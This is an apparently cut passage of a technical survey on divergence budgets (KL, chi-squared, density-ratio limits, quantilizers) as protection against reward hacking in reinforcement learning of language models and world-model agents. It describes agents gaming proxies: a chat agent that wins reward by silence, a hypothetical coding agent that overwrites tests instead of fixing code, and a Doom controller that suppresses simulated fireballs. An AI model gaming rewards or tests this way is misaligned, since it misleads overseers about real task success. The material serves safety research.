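They also tested two open reward models, one with 1.4 billion parameters and one, Starling, with 7 billion. They used each model to score 30,000 strings of random tokens, and used Starling to score 16,000 texts written by a Llama chat model. The scores looked roughly normal, and so light-tailed, except for Starling's scores on random tokens, which were ambiguous. An adversarial search for high-scoring strings found one so unlikely under the chat model that a policy using it 1% of the time would be 13.35 nats from that model, while the average reward would rise by only about 0.026.

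A KL limit works very well against that string, whose log-probability under the chat model was about −1,340, compared with −13.8 for the one-in-a-million exploit. But the search covered a tiny part of the possible strings, so it can't rule out exploits that need less KL divergence. Light tails also don't prevent overoptimization, as the falling gold reward in the experiments by Gao and colleagues shows. Kwa and colleagues suspect that error and utility were dependent in those experiments, though they allow that OpenAI's reward models may have had heavier-tailed errors than the open ones.

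In *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) compared KL with Rényi divergences, a family that can penalize large density ratios more heavily. In one experiment they made some rewards artificially heavy-tailed, and in another they attacked the reward model with adversarial tokens. In both, the higher-order Rényi penalties limited extreme proxy scores better than KL did and kept proxy and gold rewards closer together.

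### When the reference policy is an imitation

The effect of a KL limit also depends on the reference policy, which is usually a language model trained to predict what people write. Developers trust the people more than the model, but Cohen, Bengio and colleagues showed in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* (2024) that staying close to the model doesn't guarantee staying close to what people would write.

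Suppose people never use the exploit, but the model's training data doesn't rule it out, so the model gives it a probability of one in a million. The people's behaviour is then about a millionth of a nat from the model's. A policy that uses the exploit 48% of the time is 5.9 nats from the model but infinitely far from the people, whose probability of using it is zero.

Their main theorem concerns an idealized Bayesian imitator that considers every computable hypothesis about how a trusted person acts and gives more weight to those with shorter programs. Each hypothesis has a variant that makes the same predictions until some event E that has never happened before, then predicts reward-maximizing actions. The data so far fit both equally well, so the variant's weight is lower only by a factor of 2 for each extra bit in its program. With Δ extra bits, the imitator gives the switch a probability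 of at least about 2^(−Δ). A policy that always makes the switch therefore has a KL from the imitator of at most about Δ bits, or 0.69Δ nats.

The extra bits describe the reward function, the event E, the level of reward to aim for, and a search for actions that reach it. Their number doesn't depend on how long the policy runs or how safely the person behaved. More training data helps only because more of the simple events have already occurred in it, so the next unprecedented one takes more bits to describe. Cohen and colleagues prove that the number of bits needed to describe that event grows more slowly than any computable function that tends to infinity.

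The theorem has little direct relevance to the budgets discussed so far. A budget of 20 nats allows about 29 extra bits, and a program that searches for high-reward actions would surely need more. But the program counts against the budget only once, so a budget that grows with the length of the episode will eventually be large enough.

Their experiment used a 20-nat budget and a much simpler strategy. An agent wrote the teacher's lines in a chat, and an unmodified language model, Mixtral, wrote the student's lines and also served as the reference policy. The agent's reward was a classifier's score, from 0 to 1, for the sentiment of each student reply. Cohen and colleagues built the KL limit into the agent's architecture, so the divergence couldn't exceed 10 nats in some runs, or 20 in others, over a 256-token episode. They had first tried the usual fixed penalty per token, but it was either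 too weak to restrain the agent once it found a high-reward strategy or so strong that the agent never started learning.

The agent learned to say nothing, because an empty student reply counts as neutral and earns 0.5, and the agent could bring about long stretches of mutual silence. The first silences used up most of the KL. After a few of them, Mixtral assigned more silence a high probability, so continuing added very little KL. With 20 nats, the agent could also switch from double to single line spacing, which fitted more rewards into the episode. When GPT-3.5-turbo compared transcripts, it preferred the original model's teaching to the 20-nat agent's 88.7% of the time and to the 10-nat agent's 84.7% of the time.

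If the agent shows a behaviour nearly every time and its KL divergence from Mixtral is 10 nats, Mixtral must give that behaviour a probability of at least about one in 22,000. Cohen and colleagues doubt that even one in 22,000 real conversations includes a teacher who repeatedly responds to a student with silence. The agent's KL divergence from the people whose text Mixtral imitates was therefore probably larger than its divergence from Mixtral.

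The experiment supports one part of the argument, that an imitator assigns too much probability to simple patterns and an optimizer can exploit this. It doesn't test whether high-reward strategies are usually simple. Mixtral also isn't an explicit Bayesian imitator, and Cohen and colleagues say today's systems are too weak to show the full failure.

*RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* proposes changing the reference policy to a "pessimistic" imitator. This imitator gives each action the lowest probability that any sufficiently plausible hypothesis gives it, and asks a person for help with the remaining probability. If the trusted person's true policy is among those hypotheses, a limit on KL divergence from the imitator is at least as strict as the same limit on divergence from the person. Nobody yet knows how to compute a usable version. A reader in the paper's forum discussion also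 objected that the plan stops working once people want an AI to do something its demonstrators couldn't.

### Spending a budget on a few actions

The silent teacher paid for its strategy in the first few turns. A KL limit permits this because the KL of a whole episode is a sum over steps:

$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}) = \mathbb{E}_{\pi}\left[\sum_t \mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid h_t)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid h_t)\big)\right]$$

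Here h_t is everything that happened before step t. The policy can spread its KL evenly over the steps or concentrate it all in one.

Suppose a coding agent's episodes run to 2,000 tokens and the team limits KL to an average of 0.01 nats per token, which allows 20 nats per episode. If the reference policy decides in one of every million episodes to overwrite the tests instead of fixing the program, an agent that makes that decision every time uses 13.8 of those nats. The agent can then follow the reference policy without adding any KL, because a reference policy that has begun to overwrite a test file will usually carry on.

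The exploit can also be spread over several tokens. Six choices in a row, each of which the reference policy would make one time in ten, add up to the same 13.8 nats, and no single choice would stand out to someone reading the token probabilities.

Cohen and colleagues tested longer chats with the same total budget, which lowers the KL per token. The agent was silent about as often as in shorter chats with a budget of 10 nats, and more often with 20, although one might expect a lower KL per token to make its behaviour more normal. They advise developers to think about total KL instead of KL per token.

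Ordinary reinforcement learning also seems to work largely by changing the probabilities at a few token positions. *Sparse but Critical* (Qwen Pilot Team, 2026) compared a 32-billion-parameter base model with two versions trained to solve mathematics problems. The first version, trained without a KL penalty, gave almost the same probabilities as the base model at more than 83% of token positions. The second did so at more than 98%.

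The team then had the base model write answers but replaced a small share of its tokens with the trained model's. This was enough to recover the improvement from training. Putting a similarly small number of the base model's tokens into the trained model's answers lowered accuracy to the base level. Supervised fine-tuning, by contrast, changed the probabilities at many more positions.

These changes were useful, so the experiment isn't evidence of exploitation. The team also measured Jensen–Shannon divergence, which can't exceed 0.69 nats at any one position, so those measurements can't be converted into a KL budget. But an exploit could depend on equally few tokens, and the average KL per token would then be a poor indicator of it.

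### Finding the exploit

A harmful policy inside the budget does no damage unless an optimizer finds it, which is a good reply to the more extreme constructions. In the heavy-tailed example, a policy gained 15 units of reward with a KL divergence of 0.02 nats, but it relied on outputs that the reference policy produces once in a trillion draws, too rarely for any current training run to sample one.

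A reader of *Catastrophic Goodhart in RL with KL penalty* similarly objected that training would have to sample some of the extreme outputs to learn such a policy, and that developers could easily catch rewards that large as outliers. The author called the criticism fair and softened the claim, saying it could be "difficult" rather than "impossible" to tell such a policy from the reference policy. The author was mainly concerned about future methods that make a model good at optimizing even in situations it never met in training. Kwa and colleagues also point out that their low-KL policies are only one family of high-scoring policies, and that training will more likely raise both reward and KL.

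The reply is weaker for exploits that are merely rare. A calibration run of 100,000 samples has about a 10% chance of containing a one-in-a-million exploit, while a run ten times as long will probably contain it. A budget of 20 nats lets a policy use any exploit that the reference policy produces at least once in about 500 million outputs. Exploits with frequencies between about one in a hundred thousand and one in 500 million are therefore too rare for the calibration run to sample reliably but still within the budget.

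Optimizers can also find exploits without a lucky sample. If a partial version of the exploit already earns extra reward, training can approach the full version gradually. A model can work out a loophole by reasoning about the evaluator, as some of the coding models trained by Beigi and colleagues did. Kwa and colleagues used adversarial search to find a string that sampling would not have produced. The KL limit would have ruled out that string, but it wouldn't rule out a more common one.

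Much the same reply applies to the theorem by Cohen and colleagues. Their policy has to recognize an unprecedented event and then plan its way to near-maximal reward. Today's systems mostly can't do that, though the silent teacher needed no such planning. Because the reply depends on limited capability, it weakens as the optimizer gets stronger.

### If wasted KL kept the budget safe

KL limits do help in practice. *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF* (2025) reports that PPO trained against an ordinary proxy reward model did much better with KL regularization than without it. PPO evidently doesn't usually find the worst case at a given KL. One reason is that much of its KL comes from changes that don't raise the proxy score, which leaves less of the KL budget for exploits.

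The path of training also matters. *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking* (2026) tested reference resets, which replace the reference policy with the current policy at intervals. By the formula that He and colleagues give for the ideal KL-penalized policy, k such stages with penalty strength β should end at the same policy as a single run with strength β/k. Proxy scores were roughly similar, but true reward was significantly higher with resets. Real optimizers evidently stop well short of the ideal policy, and where they stop affects how much they exploit the proxy.

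If a calibrated budget was safe only because of this inefficiency, it will fail for an optimizer without it. Suppose a PPO run peaks at 20 nats, with a proxy score that the most efficient policy could reach at 5. A later algorithm that wastes nothing could have the same measured KL but use all 20 nats to raise the score. That is enough to use the one-in-a-million exploit every time, with 6 nats left over.

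A team could watch for this by comparing proxy scores at the same KL, since a more efficient optimizer will score higher. But the difference may be small. In the example with normally distributed scores, a 7% higher proxy score came with 65 times as much exploitation.

The team could instead set a KL budget that doesn't rely on waste. To keep the one-in-a-million exploit below 0.1% for every optimizer, the limit would have to be 0.0059 nats. With normally distributed proxy scores, the best policy within that limit could raise the average score by only about 0.11 standard deviations, compared with 3.2 for best-of-1,000.

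## Does any divergence budget hold for every optimizer?

The KL limit of 0.0059 nats holds for every optimizer because it comes from a calculation over all policies rather than from the peak of one run. Limits on other divergences can give the same guarantee while leaving much more room for useful optimization. But a team can't use any divergence to predict where the next optimizer's true reward will peak.

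### Equal distance, different directions

A divergence depends only on the probabilities that two policies give to their outputs, not on the true reward of those outputs. Suppose the reference policy produces two outputs equally often, one excellent and one harmful. A policy that doubles the probability of the first and leaves the second unchanged is exactly as far from the reference policy as one that does the reverse. This is true of KL, chi-squared divergence and any other measure built from density ratios.

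An optimizer passes through only one policy at each distance from the reference policy, so where its true reward peaks depends on its path. Suppose the reference policy gives an excellent answer (true reward 1) 1% of the time, an exploit (true reward −1) 1% of the time, and ordinary answers (true reward 0) otherwise. The proxy scores the excellent answer and the exploit equally. Optimizer A happens to raise the excellent answer to 50% before it starts on the exploit, so its true reward peaks at about 1.6 nats. Optimizer B learns the exploit first. Its true reward falls from the start, so its best stopping point within the same 1.6 nats is zero.

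The argument's one premise about real optimizers is that they take different paths. If they all took the same path, they would all reach the peak at the same value of any divergence that grows along it. Best-of-n and similar samplers take nearly the same path, but Gao and colleagues' gold-reward curves for best-of-n and PPO show that those two do not.

Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, give a geometric account of this. They describe a policy by its occupancy measure, which lists how often the policy takes each action in each state, with later steps counting for less. Multiplying these frequencies by the rewards and adding up gives the policy's total reward, so a reward function acts as a direction in the space of occupancy measures. When training moves the occupancy measure by a vector Δη, the true reward R changes by

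$$\Delta\eta \cdot R = |\Delta\eta|\,|R|\cos\psi$$

where ψ is the angle between the move and the true reward. A distance gives the length of the move. Without ψ, it doesn't even give the sign of the change.

An optimizer that follows the steepest increase in the proxy moves in a straight line until it reaches the boundary of what any policy can do, then turns to follow it. If a turn leaves the optimizer moving at more than 90° from the direction of the true reward, the true reward falls while the proxy keeps rising. Karwowski and colleagues sampled grid worlds, tree-shaped environments and random environments with up to 512 states, and tested proxies at a range of angles from the true reward. The true reward dropped during optimization in 19.3% of the experiments.

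Their stopping rule therefore uses direction. If a team knows that the true reward lies within an angle θ of the proxy, then a training step at angle φ to the proxy is at most φ + θ from the true reward. The step is certain to help if φ + θ is below 90°, or equivalently if cos φ > sin θ. The rule stops training at the first step that fails this test. If θ is 30°, training continues while its steps are less than 60° from the proxy.

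The test stops each run where that run's path turns, so it works for different optimizers but doesn't give a team one number to calibrate and reuse. It needs a bound on θ, which nobody can calculate without knowing something about the true reward. It also needs occupancy measures, which a team can compute exactly only in small environments. The test is also cautious. The true reward never dropped in about four-fifths of the experiments, so stopping early in those could only have lowered the final true reward.

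### Three limits on the same exploit

A worst-case bound avoids the question of paths by covering every policy within the limit. Write w for the density ratio of an output. For any quantity c that depends on the output, the new policy's average follows from the reference policy's:

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w\,c]$$

A limit on w, or on some average of it, therefore limits how much more often any policy can do a given thing. The reference policy produces the exploit once in a million outputs. If each kind of limit is set at the level that best-of-1,000 reaches, the KL limit is 5.9 nats, and the worst policy within it uses the exploit about 48% of the time.

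Best-of-n has density ratio $n u^{n-1}$ at proxy percentile u, which reaches its maximum of n at the top percentile. The limit on the largest density ratio is therefore 1,000, and no policy within it can use the exploit more than 1,000 × 0.000001 = 0.1% of the time.

Chi-squared divergence is the variance of w under the reference policy. Since w averages 1, this is the average of w² minus 1. For best-of-n,

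$$\chi^2 = \int_0^1 n^2 u^{2n-2}\,du - 1 = \frac{n^2}{2n-1} - 1 = \frac{(n-1)^2}{2n-1}$$

which Mroueh gives as an upper bound for best-of-n in general. At n = 1,000 it is about 499. Now let p be the reference policy's probability of the exploit, ε the new policy's, and $1_E$ a variable that is 1 for the exploit and 0 for everything else. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the average of a product is at most the square root of the product of the average squares, so

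$$\varepsilon - p = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}\big[(w-1)(1_E - p)\big] \le \sqrt{\chi^2\,p(1-p)}$$

With χ² = 499 and p = 0.000001, ε is at most about 2.2%. A policy that raises only the exploit's probability and scales everything else down reaches this bound exactly, so no tighter bound is possible.

| Limit, set at the best-of-1,000 level | Highest exploit rate if the reference rate is one in a million | Highest exploit rate if the reference rate is one in a billion |
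|---|---|---|
| KL of 5.9 nats | 48% | 32% |
| Chi-squared of 499 | 2.2% | 0.07% |
| Maximum density ratio of 1,000 | 0.1% | 0.0001% |

The limits differ because they weight large ratios differently. KL averages log w over the new policy's outputs, while chi-squared averages w, so an output that becomes 10,000 times more likely counts as 9.2 in the KL average and 10,000 in the chi-squared average. A maximum ratio of 1,000 does not allow an increase that large.

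These differences determine how much useful optimization a safe limit allows. Suppose a team wants to keep the probability of the one-in-a-million exploit at or below 0.1% for every optimizer, and proxy scores are normally distributed. The KL limit of 0.0059 nats lets the average proxy score rise by at most 0.11 standard deviations. A chi-squared limit of 1, which caps the exploit at the same probability, allows a rise of about 0.94 standard deviations, slightly more than the gain from best-of-3. A maximum density ratio of 1,000 allows about 3.4, which is more than the gain from best-of-1,000.

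### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's quantilizer (2016) is an agent built around a limit on the density ratio. A q-quantilizer ranks the reference policy's actions by their expected score on the proxy and picks one at random from the top fraction q, in proportion to the reference policy's probabilities. No action becomes more than 1/q times as likely. For any cost c that is never negative,

$$\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[c] = \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[w\,c] \le \frac{1}{q}\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[c]$$

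The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, the research nonprofit where Taylor worked, summarized her results in *New paper* (2015). In the summary's two examples, a 0.1-quantilizer has at most 10 times the reference policy's expected cost, and a 0.01-quantilizer has at most 100 times.

The bound holds for any harm, including one that nobody has thought of, no matter how wrong the proxy is about it. It doesn't depend on how well the agent ranks its actions, so a more capable agent with the same q and reference distribution has the same bound, which is what bounded-harm transfer requires.

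Taylor also showed that no other strategy with this guarantee gets a higher proxy score than a quantilizer. Suppose a strategy keeps every possible cost within 1/q times the reference policy's. One possible cost is 1 for a single action and 0 for all others, so the strategy can't make any action more than 1/q times as likely as it is under the reference policy. The highest proxy score within that limit comes from putting as much probability as allowed on the top-ranked actions, which is what a quantilizer does.

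Best-of-n has the same guarantee with n in place of 1/q. Its output is one of n draws, so its expected cost is at most the expected total for all n, which is n times the expected cost of one draw. The proof requires no assumptions about the proxy.

MIRI presents quantilizers partly as a fix for "satisficing", where an agent looks for any action that is good enough. A satisficing agent might build a second agent that maximizes, because that is an effective way to get a good enough result. A quantilizer would build one at most 1/q times as often as the reference policy does, so with most reference policies it would almost never build one.

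The guarantee is only useful if the reference policy rarely does harm. If that policy deletes a user's files in one task out of 100,000, a 0.001-quantilizer could delete them in one task out of 100. The forum post *when to use quantilization* justifies relying on the reference policy by arguing that teachers may forget some failures when they write a reward function, but shouldn't forget the mistakes they often make themselves. The guarantee offers little protection against a mistake that is common in the demonstrations and missing from the proxy.

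Taylor identified another one, in which ordinary actions tend to have very large good or bad effects. Suppose the reference policy's actions do 10 units of harm and 10 units of good on average. A 0.01-quantilizer could do 1,000 units of harm, with no guarantee that the good would also increase.

### Chi-squared and the accuracy of the proxy

The quantilizer's guarantee assumes nothing about the proxy. In *Correlated Proxies*, Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024) get a different kind of guarantee by assuming that the proxy correlates with the true reward over the states and actions that the reference policy visits. They call a proxy r-correlated if this correlation is r > 0. The proxy may be wrong by any amount for other states and actions.

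Let G be a policy's gain in true reward over the reference policy, and G̃ its gain in proxy reward, each in standard deviations under the reference policy. Laidlaw and colleagues proved that every policy satisfies

$$G \ge \frac{1}{r}\left(\tilde G - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

provided it never does anything that the reference policy never does. Here χ² compares the two policies' occupancy measures. If the proxy gain exceeds the square-root term, the true reward has improved, whichever optimizer found the policy.

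For best-of-n with normally distributed proxy scores, the condition quickly becomes stricter as n grows. It requires a correlation above 0.67 at n = 10, above 0.93 at n = 100 and above 0.99 at n = 1,000. With a lower correlation, the true reward may still improve, but the theorem doesn't guarantee it.

This is the same test as the stopping rule of Karwowski and colleagues, in a different geometry. If r is the cosine of an angle θ between the two rewards, and the square root of χ² is the length of the move away from the reference policy, the condition is again cos φ > sin θ. Karwowski and colleagues apply the test to each step, while Laidlaw and colleagues apply it to the whole move. The angle used by Karwowski and colleagues gives no extra weight to what the reference policy does often, so a small θ rules out a large error on a rare action. The correlation used by Laidlaw and colleagues can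 be high despite such an error, and the χ² term allows for the possibility that the policy has moved towards it.

*Generalisation of RLHF under Reward Shift and Clipped KL Regularisation* (2026) uses the same Cauchy–Schwarz step to bound a reward model's average error on a new policy's data. The bound is the model's root-mean-square error on its training distribution multiplied by √(1 + χ²), where χ² is the chi-squared divergence of the new policy's data from the reward model's training data. At χ² = 499 the multiplier is about 22, so a reward model with a root-mean-square error of 0.1 in training could be wrong by about 2.2 on average after optimization.

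Laidlaw and colleagues compare occupancy measures as well as actions because small changes in action can add up to a very different state. In their glucose simulator, a policy gives insulin to a diabetic patient, and the proxy reward overweights saving money. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time stays close to the reference policy in its actions, but the patient's glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. They prove that limiting the divergence between action distributions gives no general lower bound on true reward.

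Their experiments used PPO to train policies on hackable proxies in five environments, under several kinds of penalty. The table gives the median true reward over five runs. For chatbots, action and occupancy penalties are the same.

| Training | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic | Glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Gridworld |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference policy) | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
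| Proxy, no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| Chi-squared penalty on actions | −1.29 | −12.29 | −74.8 | 16.94 | 6.24 |
| KL penalty on state–action occupancy | −1.25 | −11.73 | −48.9 | same as actions | 6.86 |
| Chi-squared penalty on state–action occupancy | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | same as actions | 9.17 |
| True reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tried | 8.54 |

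Switching from actions to occupancy accounted for most of the difference in the glucose task, and switching from KL to chi-squared accounted for little. In the gridworld, the improvement came from combining the two changes. In the chatbot task, chi-squared did only slightly better, with 16.94 against 16.81.

These numbers are for the best penalty strength in each case, and finding it required the true reward. The theorem suggests a strength, σ√(1 − r²), where σ is the standard deviation of the proxy reward, but a team needs to know r to use it. The theorem covers all optimizers, but the experiments used only PPO, so they don't test whether a penalty strength chosen for PPO suits another optimizer.

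### What a KL limit can guarantee

KL limits have worst-case bounds too, if one assumes enough about rare events. Mroueh considers rewards that are sub-Gaussian under the reference policy, which means roughly that extreme values are no more common than under a normal distribution with standard deviation σ. Every policy with finite KL then satisfies

$$\big|\mathbb{E}_{\pi}[r] - \mathbb{E}_{\mathrm{ref}}[r]\big| \le \sqrt{2\sigma^2\,\mathrm{KL}}$$

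The square root matches the early part of the curves that Gao and colleagues measured. Since the inequality works in both directions, applying it to the true reward also limits the loss to 3.4σ at 5.9 nats. For slightly heavier tails, called sub-gamma, the bound has an extra term proportional to the KL. Kwa and colleagues showed that there is no bound for properly heavy tails.

The σ in this formula is the sub-Gaussian parameter, which can be much larger than the standard deviation a team would measure. Suppose the exploit does harm D and all other outputs do none. With a reference rate of one in a million, the standard deviation of the harm is 0.001D, and using that as σ gives a maximum expected loss of 0.0034D at 5.9 nats. The real worst case is 0.48D, about 140 times as much. The smallest σ that satisfies the sub-Gaussian condition is about 0.19D, which gives a valid limit of 0.65D, but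 a team would have to know about the rare disaster in advance to choose that σ.

Mroueh also extends the bound from proxy to gold reward, but only as an upper bound on the improvement. If the proxy increasingly overestimates the gold reward as the policy moves away from the reference, the upper bound on the gold gain drops below the square-root curve. This helps explain why gold reward is disappointing at high KL, but it doesn't limit how far gold reward can fall. If the proxy's error were at most ε on every output, the gold gain could be at most 2ε below the proxy gain, and no divergence limit would be necessary. Laidlaw and colleagues reject this assumption because they found that realistic proxies can be wrong by arbitrarily large amounts in some states.

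### A KL budget that depends on the proxy's data

Mroueh's ceiling rises with KL for ever, but a reward model learns only so much from its data. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting Scaling Laws for Reward Optimization*, ask how large a KL budget a given amount of preference data can support. In their model, each possible answer has an independent, normally distributed gold reward with standard deviation σ. An optimizer sees M comparisons between pairs of answers, and each answer is relevant to a given prompt with probability p. For every policy within K nats of the reference, they proved that the average gain in gold reward is at most

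$$\sigma\sqrt{2\min\{K,\ \log(1+2pM)\}}$$

The K part comes from the same argument as Mroueh's bound. The other part comes from counting answers. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are relevant to the prompt. The data contain no information about any other answer, so choosing one gains nothing on average. At best, an optimizer finds the highest of about 2pM normal draws, and the expected maximum of N such draws is at most σ√(2 log N) above their mean.

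They also constructed a dataset and a proxy that come within a constant factor of this limit. They therefore advise letting K grow like log M. A tenfold increase in comparisons adds about 2.3 nats, and going from 600 comparisons to 300,000 adds about 6.2. A team that retrains its reward model on a different amount of data should expect the right KL budget to change, even if it keeps the same optimizer.

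The theorem limits how much optimization can gain but not how much it can lose. In the model, the ideal proxy is the average gold reward of each answer given the data, and optimizing that proxy harder never lowers the expected gold reward. KL beyond log M then adds no gain but does no harm. Optimization lowers the expected gold reward only when the proxy has errors worse than those caused by missing data, as real reward models do.

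The experiments follow the design of Gao and colleagues with newer models. A reward model with 70 billion parameters supplied the gold scores, and Aouad and colleagues trained proxies with 0.6, 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on between 600 and 300,000 of its comparisons. For each proxy, they found the highest gold reward that best-of-n reached on 128 new prompts. For the smallest proxy, this maximum closely followed the square root of log M (R² = 0.992), though log M fitted almost as well (0.990). For the two larger proxies trained on clean labels, the square root fitted significantly better. The pattern held when noise flipped about a third of the labels.

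The advice is about the peak's position, but these fits describe its height. A team would also have to calibrate the constant factor in a budget "of order log M". Log M is 12.6 for the largest dataset, but each prompt had 8,192 candidates, which limits best-of-n to about 8 nats. A peak beyond that would not have shown up.

The experiments also provide little evidence about different optimizers. Aouad and colleagues compared best-of-n with a sampled approximation of the most KL-efficient policy. Both methods reweighted the same 8,192 answers from the same reference policy, and samplers of this kind take nearly the same path anyway. They did not train a policy, leaving that to future work.

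### The price of a worst-case bound

Each of these guarantees depends on a reference policy that someone has to trust. In *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025) observe that KL penalties can work well for language models when the reference policy is good enough, and they study tasks that lack one. A policy kept close to a poor reference policy will also perform poorly. In the pandemic simulator, the chi-squared occupancy penalty improved the true reward from −12.26 to −11.17, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

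Loosening the limit has its own drawbacks. *A Theory of Policy Optimization in Post-Training* (2026) analyses a basic policy-gradient method and finds that the policy can get close to the best possible reward only if the KL penalty is weak. But a weak penalty doesn't pull the policy back strongly until the best responses have become exponentially rarer. More labels don't necessarily help either. In *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), the bound on lost reward includes a factor that can grow without limit when the optimized policy often produces outputs that almost never appear in the labelled data. The remedy in that case is to collect labels on the outputs that the policy might move towards.

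Checking that a trained network respects a limit is also hard. A team can compute the density ratio for any one text exactly by scoring that text with both models. Sampling can't establish the maximum ratio over all possible texts, because it gives only a lower bound. Sampling can also underestimate the chi-squared divergence. Suppose a policy uses the one-in-a-million exploit 1% of the time, which gives a chi-squared divergence of about 100. A sample of 100 outputs has a 37% chance of containing no exploit, and the estimate would then be about zero.

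Occupancy ratios are even harder to estimate, because nobody can compute them directly for a large environment. Laidlaw and colleagues trained a second network to tell the two policies' behaviour apart and estimated the ratio from its output. If the reference policy's samples don't contain the exploit, the network has no data to distinguish a probability of one in a million from one in a billion. *PoEM* (2026), which predicts the result of reinforcement learning from existing policies, has the same weakness, because a rare exploit missing from the calibration set can dominate the prediction error without changing the measured coverage.

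A team can instead enforce the limit by construction, as best-of-n and quantilizers do automatically. For a trained model, the team could draw an output, keep it with probability min(1, C/w), and otherwise replace it with a fresh one from the reference policy, where w is the output's probability under the trained model divided by its probability under the reference policy. No output is then more than C + 1 times as likely as under the reference policy. But for a PPO policy at 20 nats, the geometric mean of w over its outputs is about 500 million. With C = 1,000, the sampler would keep a typical output about twice in a million draws, so the team would effectively be serving the reference policy.

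Long tasks cause the same problem because the density ratio of a whole episode is the product of the ratios at each step, as in the proof in *Offline KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning with Stochastic Transitions* (2026). A limit of 1.1 per step allows a ratio of about 13,800 over 100 steps, so a course of action that the reference policy takes once in a million episodes could occur in 1.4% of them. Keeping the whole episode's ratio at or below 1,000 requires a limit of about 1.07 per step for 100 steps, and about 1.0035 for 2,000.

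MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games, where each decision multiplies the limit by another 1/q. A per-step limit is enough only if each action does its harm separately and doesn't change later situations, in which case the total expected harm rises by no more than the per-step factor. A limit on the divergence of occupancy measures covers later situations directly and avoids the multiplication, but the glucose policy shows that small changes in action can quickly reach it.

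## Do budgets transfer for policies trained inside a learned world model?

In the glucose experiment by Laidlaw and colleagues, the reward was flawed but the simulator was treated as correct. When the simulator is a learned world model, it has errors too. A world model is a neural network that predicts the next state from the current state and an action. Developers train it on recordings of the real environment and then train a policy inside it, which costs less than training in the real environment and avoids damaging robots. The proxy is the simulated return, the total reward along a predicted trajectory. Even if the reward function is correct, a policy can exploit this proxy by earning reward in situations that would never occur in reality.

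Errors compound because each prediction is the input to the next one. If the model gets one step in a hundred badly wrong, about 10% of 10-step trajectories contain an error, and 63% of 100-step trajectories do. After the first error, the model may be predicting from a state unlike any in its training data, so more errors are likely. Optimization can also make errors more frequent, because if 1% of the actions in each state lead to a prediction that is wrong in the policy's favour, the policy can learn to choose one of them at every step.

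This adds another kind of stopping budget, a limit on rollout length, which is the number of steps the model predicts before a simulated trajectory ends. Some systems use the world model to search for a good sequence of actions before each decision instead of training a policy, and their budget is usually a number of search iterations.

### An agent that stopped the fireballs

*World Models* (Ha and Schmidhuber, 2018) is an early example of training a policy inside a learned world model. The agent played a scenario from the video game Doom in which monsters throw fireballs at the player. The score is the number of time steps survived, up to 2,100, and an average of 750 counts as solving the task. Ha and Schmidhuber recorded 10,000 games played at random and used them to train a world model to predict the next compressed frame and whether the player dies. They then used CMA-ES, an evolutionary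 algorithm, to train a controller with only 1,088 parameters entirely inside the world model.

In the first experiments, the controller learned to move in ways that stopped the simulated monsters from ever firing or extinguished fireballs as they formed. Neither trick works in the real game. The controller received the world model's internal memory as input, which made such tricks easier to find.

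Ha and Schmidhuber countered this with randomness. Their world model predicts a distribution over next frames, and a temperature setting controls how random the samples are. They trained controllers at five temperatures and tested each one in 100 real games.

| Temperature | Average simulated score | Average real score |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 2,086 | 193 |
| 0.50 | 2,060 | 196 |
| 1.00 | 1,145 | 868 |
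| 1.15 | 918 | 1,092 |
| 1.30 | 732 | 753 |

Random play scores 210 in the real game, so the controllers with almost perfect simulated scores had learned nothing useful. At a temperature of 0.10, the simulated monsters never fired, whatever the player did. At 1.15, the simulated game was harder than the real one, and the controller scored higher in the real game than in the simulated one. At 1.30, the simulated game was so hard that the controller learned less.

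The temperature needs calibration, just as a stopping budget does. The experimenters had to play the real game to find that 1.15 worked best, and they did so with only one optimizer and a very small controller. Randomness makes exploits less reliable but doesn't remove them, so a stronger optimizer might still use them at 1.15.

### A bound for every policy near the data

*When to Trust Your Model* (Janner, Fu and colleagues, 2019) derives a worst-case bound on the gap between simulated and real return. The bound compares the new policy π with π_D, the policy that collected the world model's training data. Its two error terms are both total variation distances, which measure the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions assign to the same event.

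- The model error ε_m is the distance between the predicted and real next state and reward, averaged over the situations that π_D meets, at the time step where this average is largest.
- The policy shift ε_π is the largest distance, in any state, between the action probabilities of π and π_D.

Let η be the real return, η̂ the simulated return, γ the discount factor that makes later rewards count for less, and r_max the largest possible reward. Then

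$$\eta[\pi] \ge \hat\eta[\pi] - \left[\frac{2\gamma r_{\max}(\epsilon_m + 2\epsilon_\pi)}{(1-\gamma)^2} + \frac{4 r_{\max}\epsilon_\pi}{1-\gamma}\right]$$

The proof has two steps. The first runs π and π_D side by side in the real environment. At each step they choose different actions with probability at most ε_π, which limits how quickly their trajectories can diverge and therefore how much their returns can differ. The second step compares the return of π_D in the real environment with that of π in the simulator. Here the trajectories can diverge because of a different action or a wrong prediction, with a combined probability of at most ε_m + ε_π per step. Adding the limits on the two differences gives the bound.

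Neither step depends on how anyone found π, so the bound covers every policy within the shift, as bounded-harm transfer requires.

But the numbers are poor. With a discount of 0.99, rewards between 0 and 1, and both errors at 0.01, the penalty in brackets is

$$\frac{2 \times 0.99 \times 0.03}{0.0001} + \frac{4 \times 0.01}{0.01} = 594 + 4 = 598$$

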